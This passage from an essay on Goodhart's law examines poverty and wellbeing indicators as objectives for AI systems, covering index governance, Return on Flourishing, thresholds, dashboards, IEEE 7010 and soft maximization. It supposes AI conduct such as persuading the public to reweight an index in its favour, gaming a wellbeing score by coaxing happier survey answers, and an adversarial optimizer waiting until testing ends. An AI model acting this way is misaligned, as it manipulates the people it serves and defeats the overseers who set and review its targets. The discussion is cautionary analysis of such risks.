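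One good report does not settle whether the reform was wise, because the test of an evaluator's independence is what it publishes when poverty rises. The consortium could comment on the figures in detail because INEGI had released so much. A law requiring INEGI to keep publishing its code and data would preserve some of the outside scrutiny that CONEVAL used to provide. Separating the evaluator from those it evaluates would matter more if an AI agent had a poverty target. If the agent also cleaned the survey data or wrote the code that calculated the index, it would be marking its own work, as the teachers in Madhya Pradesh did.

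### Who may change the indicators

The fact that an independent office can apply a definition of poverty honestly does not entitle it to choose the definition. Sen would leave that choice to democratic debate, and some countries have tried to involve the public. El Salvador consulted people living in poverty before it designed its national MPI. The index covers crime, restrictions caused by insecurity, and access to public spaces for recreation, none of which is in the global MPI. Researchers using another method, the consensual approach, ask a sample of the public which things everyone should be able to afford, and count only those that a majority considers necessary.

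Participation does not guarantee a sensible result. People who have never had safe water at home may not think to ask for it. Groups with opposing aims may agree on a list that serves none of them. Manheim thinks using an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing. He recommends structured discussions in which people state their disagreements and then look for a compromise they can all accept. These discussions take a lot of time and money, so they suit a national poverty index better than a minor local target.

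Indicators also need revision, since an optimizer will find the weaknesses in any list that stays the same for long enough. But every revision is an opportunity to replace an embarrassing indicator with a flattering one. One safeguard is to calculate past and present poverty under both the old and new definitions and publish all four figures. If NITI Aayog had published a version with anaemia beside its own, readers could have seen how much of the fall in poverty depended on leaving anaemia out. It would also help to bar anyone judged by the index from proposing changes to it, and to apply changes only from the next period.

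An AI system that talks to the public could influence how an index weights its indicators without having a formal role in the decision. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two indicators, and an agent can raise the first by ten points and the second by two. The index would rise by six points. But the agent could first use a few million conversations about what matters in life to persuade people that the first indicator deserves nine-tenths of the weight. If the index were revised to match, the same work would raise it by 9.2 points. The extra 3.2 points, more than half the original gain, would come from persuasion alone. Scoring the agent by the weights in force when it started would remove this incentive until the next revision.

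The influence could be unintentional too. If a chatbot has gradually lowered its users' expectations, they may sincerely vote to drop an indicator they would once have defended. If people ask it to draft their submissions to a public consultation, as some already do, thousands of them will share its phrasing and emphasis. A government could instead choose citizens by lot, pay them to spend several days with experts and with people who live in poverty, and hold the discussions without the AI system whose target they are setting. They would still arrive with opinions the system had helped to form.

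## Limits on how an indicator may be used

Even if citizens chose the indicators well and statisticians measured them honestly, an AI system that optimized the total hard enough could still cause the hidden losses that the omitted-attribute theorem describes. Some researchers therefore want to restrict which decisions an indicator may be used to make, or how hard an AI system may work to raise it. One recent proposal is to make wellbeing the objective and add safeguards against the consequences.

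### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, divide human flourishing into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Their flourishing score, F, is a weighted sum of the six, with weights that add up to 1. Return on Flourishing (RoF) compares the change in this score with its cost:

RoF = change in F ÷ resources invested

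Most AI systems today, they argue, maximize some quantity Π, such as profit, engagement or output. They propose that future systems maximize

R = αΠ + βF

where α and β are weights. As AI makes goods abundant, β would approach 1 and flourishing would come to dominate. The formula does not guarantee this, because the balance also depends on α and on the units. If F runs from 0 to 100, Π is profit in dollars and both weights are 1, an extra $101 of profit makes up for a fall in F from 100 to 0.

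Yet Ruan and colleagues write that RoF is not ready to serve on its own as an AI system's reward. Nobody has calibrated its weights or tried the framework in the field. Some of the indicators would also be easy to abuse. Surveys are too slow and expensive for most companies, so the framework adds data that institutions already collect, such as divorce rates as an indicator for relationships. A government could lower the divorce rate by making it harder to leave a marriage.

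In place of an automatic reward, they offer five conditions. An organization should ordinarily approve or expand an AI project only if:

1. its overall RoF is positive, compared with what would have happened without it;
2. no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance;
3. no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss;
4. the result holds under other weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about what caused the change;
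5. the project does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

The second and third conditions are non-compensatory rules, under which a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a serious loss in another. The fifth condition matters because RoF is a ratio and so favours small, cheap projects. A $1,000 leaflet that raises F by 0.01 has twice the RoF of a $1 million clinic that raises F by 5.

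Ruan and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an imaginary service company that introduces generative AI, affecting about 2,000 jobs. The company introduces it unit by unit over twelve months, so that units still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15 percent, errors fall by 12 percent and the project makes money, but workers report less autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case would count the project as a success, but it would not automatically pass under the five conditions. The company would have to redesign it, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay, and then test it again.

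These figures are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but don't show that it works. The design could also miss a loss of skill or purpose that takes longer than a year to appear, because the company has no comparison group left once the last unit has adopted the system.

### Whether the safeguards fit the weighted sum

Suppose each dimension has a weight of one sixth and the company has agreed on a threshold of 50 for all of them. An AI system proposes three plans:

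| | Financial | Relational | Each of the other four | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Plan A | 96 | 40 | 60 | 62.7 |
| Plan B | 84 | 50 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Plan C | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62.0 |

The weighted sum ranks plan A first, but the threshold rules it out. An optimizer that must respect the threshold then chooses plan B, which lowers relationships to exactly 50, over plan C, which harms nobody. The other conditions might prevent this. People could judge a ten-point loss unacceptable, and doubling the weight on relationships would put plan C ahead, at 62.0 against 60.6. Both safeguards depend on human judgement about which losses and alternative weights to consider, and the formula for R includes neither safeguard.

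The company could instead let the AI system maximize R freely and apply the five conditions to whatever it proposes. The risk of approving a harmful plan then grows with the number of proposals. If each harmful plan has a 5 percent chance of passing a pilot because of noise in the surveys, and the system submits fifty of them, the chance that at least one passes is 92 percent. A second pilot with new data would catch most of the harmful plans that pass the first.

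The safeguards can work as a veto over the weighted sum, but they do not make it a safe objective. In their conclusion, Ruan and colleagues still call for building flourishing directly into objective functions, but they make a much stronger case for a procedure that people use to judge AI projects.

### Minimum levels

Setting a minimum level for an attribute stops an optimizer from sacrificing it entirely. In the earlier example with health, schooling, housing and free time, the optimizer used a proxy that ignored free time, so it cut free time to 0.1 and left true value at 5.46. If the optimizer can't take free time below 8, it ends with 10.7 units of each of the other three and a true value of 9.18, close to the best possible 9.21.

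The optimizer leaves people with exactly the minimum free time, because it can always raise its score by using any excess elsewhere. The minimum is in effect a target, so whoever sets it decides how much free time people get. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that because metrics can look objective, using them can take political decisions away from democratic processes. Ruan and colleagues likewise say that the deploying organization should not set the thresholds alone.

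A minimum protects only the attributes that someone thought to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule that keeps every attribute the score leaves out at its present level. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, which they consider a hard problem. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar use for their human power metric, as a limit that an AI system must respect while pursuing some other goal. They warn that this limit may be impossible to satisfy.

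A threshold can rule out plans with large benefits. With a threshold of 50, a plan that halved workplace injuries would fail if it lowered the relational score from 50.5 to 49.5, while a plan that lowered the score from 90 to 51 would pass. In a poor country, many people start below any decent minimum, so the government needs a further rule about whom to help first. If one minimum has absolute priority, the government may spend its whole budget on tiny gains toward it.

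A geometric mean is a milder alternative. Ruan and colleagues cite the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which uses one to combine seven dimensions and has scored 28 models. As in the HDI, a low score in one dimension pulls the result down, but a high score in another can still compensate for it. Halving one score and doubling another leaves the mean unchanged.

### Dashboards and alarms

An organization can also publish the indicators side by side without adding them up. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends such a slate of metrics, together with qualitative accounts. Readers can then see that plan A lowers the relationships score to 40, which the total hides.

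Another reason to distrust totals is statistical. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) points out that averaging several independent measures of a goal reduces ordinary errors, but the average is as prone to extreme errors as the worst measure in it. If four surveys score a district at 50 and a misplaced digit makes the fifth score 500, the average is 140, while the median is still 50. The median works for repeated measures of the same thing, but a median across health, schooling and housing could hide a disaster in one of them.

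Software cannot maximize a dashboard without a rule for choosing between plans that do better on different indicators. A rule that accepts only plans that lower no indicator could reject most harmless plans. If a harmless plan has a 10 percent chance of appearing to lower each of twelve indicators, and these errors are independent, it has only a 28 percent chance of passing. Alternatively, a manager could decide each case. But if the company then trained software to imitate the manager's decisions, the software would learn the weights they implied, which would recreate a single total that nobody had published.

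An AI has no direct incentive to raise an indicator that is kept out of its objective and used only as an alarm. The time Chinese pupils spent on homework was a useful warning sign partly because nobody rewarded a chatbot for increasing it. Ruan and colleagues suggest watching for rising loneliness, distress or loss of agency, which might reveal a problem long before a technical failure does.

A warning indicator is of no use if nobody has to act on it. Facebook's users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse, but the company still used the target metric to decide which changes to launch. Acting on a warning indicator can also make it less reliable. If engineers keep adjusting a chatbot until reported loneliness stops rising, they have started to optimize the loneliness score, and the version that passes may be one whose users have stopped admitting that they are lonely.

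Silence during testing is also weak evidence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law is hard to observe at low levels of optimization, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. Some alarms are also ambiguous. As Ruan and colleagues acknowledge, heavier use of support services may mean that people are worse off or that help has become easier to get. Stopping a project because help has become easier to get would throw away a real improvement. Because an alarm responds only to decline, it gives a system that could make people much better off no reason to do so.

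### Impact assessment under IEEE 7010

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes IEEE 7010-2020, a procedure for studying how an AI system affects people's lives, and lists it as an active standard (IEEE, 2020). *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), a paper by members of the working group behind the standard, describes how the procedure works. Staff first write down what the system is for, who will use it, who else it might affect and what good or harm it could do. They then interview the users and others who might be affected. For a school product, this would include parents and administrators as well as pupils and teachers. The organization next builds a dashboard of indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, community and government, and plans how to collect data at the start and over time. It uses the results to improve the system.

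Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, imagine a company developing an AI assistant that suggests games, stories and online content for parents and children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families most, but recognizes that parents might spend less time with their children. A count of completed activities would not reveal this, but conversations with parents and local nurseries before launch might, and data collected afterwards could show whether it had happened.

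Impact assessment helps keep developers from overlooking a product's effects. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) favours IEEE 7010 for its breadth. Other approaches concentrate on bias and transparency, while a developer using IEEE 7010 might notice that a product increases air pollution.

The IEEE procedure is a weak defence against a company that does not want to find out whether its product causes harm. IEEE classifies the document as a recommended practice, which is less stringent than a full standard because it sets out what organizations should do rather than what they must do. The company chooses the indicators, may adapt them, and can launch a product even after finding harm. Havrda and Rakova want governments and civil rights groups to take part through shared testing systems, which would supply some of the independence that audits need. Schiff and colleagues' case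 studies are hypothetical, so they are not evidence that the procedure changes what companies build.

Havrda and Rakova treat wellbeing indicators as only a partial answer. They note that people tend to game metrics, and that indicators are one of several tools in public policy. Careful assessment also takes time. If the children's assistant would help 100,000 families, they would lose 50,000 family-years of help during a six-month delay.

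### Targets that people keep changing

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of repeated updating, a person reviews the state of the world at fixed intervals and then keeps the robot's proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This limits how long a bad proxy can do damage. It works only if the robot doesn't change the world much between reviews.

In the four-attribute example, when each attribute stands at 10, the robot starts converting one unit of free time, which the proxy ignores, into the other three attributes each month. A review after three months shows free time at 7 and true value down only slightly, from 9.21 to 9.14. A review after a year shows free time at 0.1 and true value at 5.46.

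Updating works better still when the robot must leave uncounted attributes alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this rule, and with diminishing returns, the process leads to the best possible state if each proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most and the least value per unit of resources. Suppose health stands at 4, schooling at 8, housing at 12 and free time at 16:

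| | Health | Schooling | Housing | Free time | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 8.72 |
| After a proxy covering health and free time | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 9.17 |
| After a proxy covering schooling and housing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.21 |

Neither proxy covers more than two of the four attributes, yet together they reach the optimum.

The result is attractive, but it assumes that the person making the updates can see every attribute and knows the marginal value of each. With capability indicators, people often lack this information. The robot must also leave people free to change its target, which a chatbot that influences its users' opinions might not do.

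Another obstacle is that wellbeing changes slowly while AI optimization cycles are fast, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*. A company that adjusts its feed every week and surveys users once a year makes 52 changes between surveys, and cannot easily tell which ones affected wellbeing. It could adjust the feed less often, but then useful changes would arrive more slowly.

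### Soft maximization

It is also possible to leave the objective alone and weaken the search. Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses its actions at random, but with better-scoring actions more likely. The chance of each action is proportional to

2^(strength × score)

Suppose action A scores 4 and action B scores 3. B is really worth 3, but the designers are unsure whether A is worth 4 or, because the metric omits something terrible, −20.

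| Strength | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average result if A is worth 4 | Average result if A is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 3.67 | −12.3 |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 3.97 | −19.3 |
| Always the top score | 100% | 0% | 4.00 | −20.0 |

At strength 1, softness causes a loss of 0.33 if the metric is right and prevents a loss of 7.7 if it is wrong. At strength 5, it causes almost no loss and prevents little. Heitzig and Potham say that designers must balance these two risks, but do not say which strength does so.

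If the designers knew how likely the error was, they would not need to randomize. In this example they should always choose B if the chance that A is terrible is above 1 in 24, and always choose A if it is lower. Soft maximization is a hedge for people who cannot estimate that chance. But it is a poor defence against harm that cannot be undone. If the robot faces the same choice ten times at strength 1, it has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of avoiding A every time.

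The formula also works poorly when there are many options. If B competes with 1,000 useless actions that each score 0, a robot at strength 1 chooses B less than 1 percent of the time. *Embedded Agency* discusses a different method, quantilization, which picks at random among the good-enough options in a set that people trust as a whole. Suppose experienced officials have drawn up 1,000 plans, one of which would be disastrous, and an AI agent picks at random from the 100 that score highest. Even if the disastrous plan scores highest, the agent has only a 1 percent chance of choosing it, though it also has only a 1 percent chance of choosing the best plan. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted sets would come from, which is a serious problem for actions that nobody has tried.

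Researchers can use simulations to study how much pressure is too much. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the true reward at full pressure minus the true reward at the best level of pressure. For the proxy that ignores free time, this is 5.46 − 9.21, or −3.75. Designers can calculate this only if they know the true reward, as they do in a simulation but not for people's freedom.

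*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects less intense optimization as a safety measure because it restricts all of an agent's planning and would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to training that ignores outcomes beyond a limited time, so that an agent gains nothing from elaborate long-term schemes. When the aim is to improve people's capabilities, a short horizon would exclude the main benefits of schooling or childhood nutrition, which arrive decades later. A person would have to judge in advance which actions were likely to produce those benefits.

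### The case for optimizing wellbeing anyway

These limits could leave the world worse off if AI systems maximize revenue instead. Companies will keep optimizing even though researchers have found flaws in wellbeing indicators. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* therefore proposes that social media platforms maximize a long-term measure of collective wellbeing rather than their own engagement targets. Van der Maden and colleagues also treat wellbeing as the overarching aim, and argue that it captures many of the social concerns that AI systems should address.

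*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues more broadly that developers should try to build systems that support flourishing, and check whether they do. It criticizes safety rules for providing a "floor without ceiling", because a chatbot can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users or make them dependent. It compares this with a doctor who prevents disease but never promotes health. One of its suggested measures is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while also teaching her to do it alone. The ordinary chatbot in Turkish classrooms would have failed this test.

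Laukkonen and colleagues argue that flourishing is too varied to reduce to one reward signal, and that trying to define it in a static reward function is like trying to write a contract that covers every possible future. They would rather let communities adapt AI systems to their own values, with many centres of oversight. This avoids imposing one idea of a good life, but each community would still need some way to tell whether its system was helping, and would face the same problems with indicators on a smaller scale.

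The opposing view is right that a rule against using wellbeing indicators would favour whatever companies already measure, but that does not justify making wellbeing the main objective. Facebook said its "meaningful social interactions" target was meant to improve wellbeing, but it ended up rewarding quarrels.

A company could give wellbeing a small weight and also set minimum levels. Suppose one version of a chatbot earns $100 million and scores 50 for wellbeing, while another earns $99.9 million and scores 60. If the minimum is 50, both are allowed, and a company that maximized revenue would choose the first. If it valued each point of wellbeing at $50,000, it would choose the second. But it still would not give up $2 million for the same ten points, so users would lose the larger improvements that a heavier weight would have produced.

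A small weight reduces the pressure on the indicator but does not remove it. A strong optimizer would still search for ways to raise the wellbeing score without reducing revenue, and the easiest might be to persuade users to give happier answers. The company would do better to base that part of the objective on evidence the chatbot cannot easily influence, such as whether people can still do a task by themselves when the chatbot is switched off.
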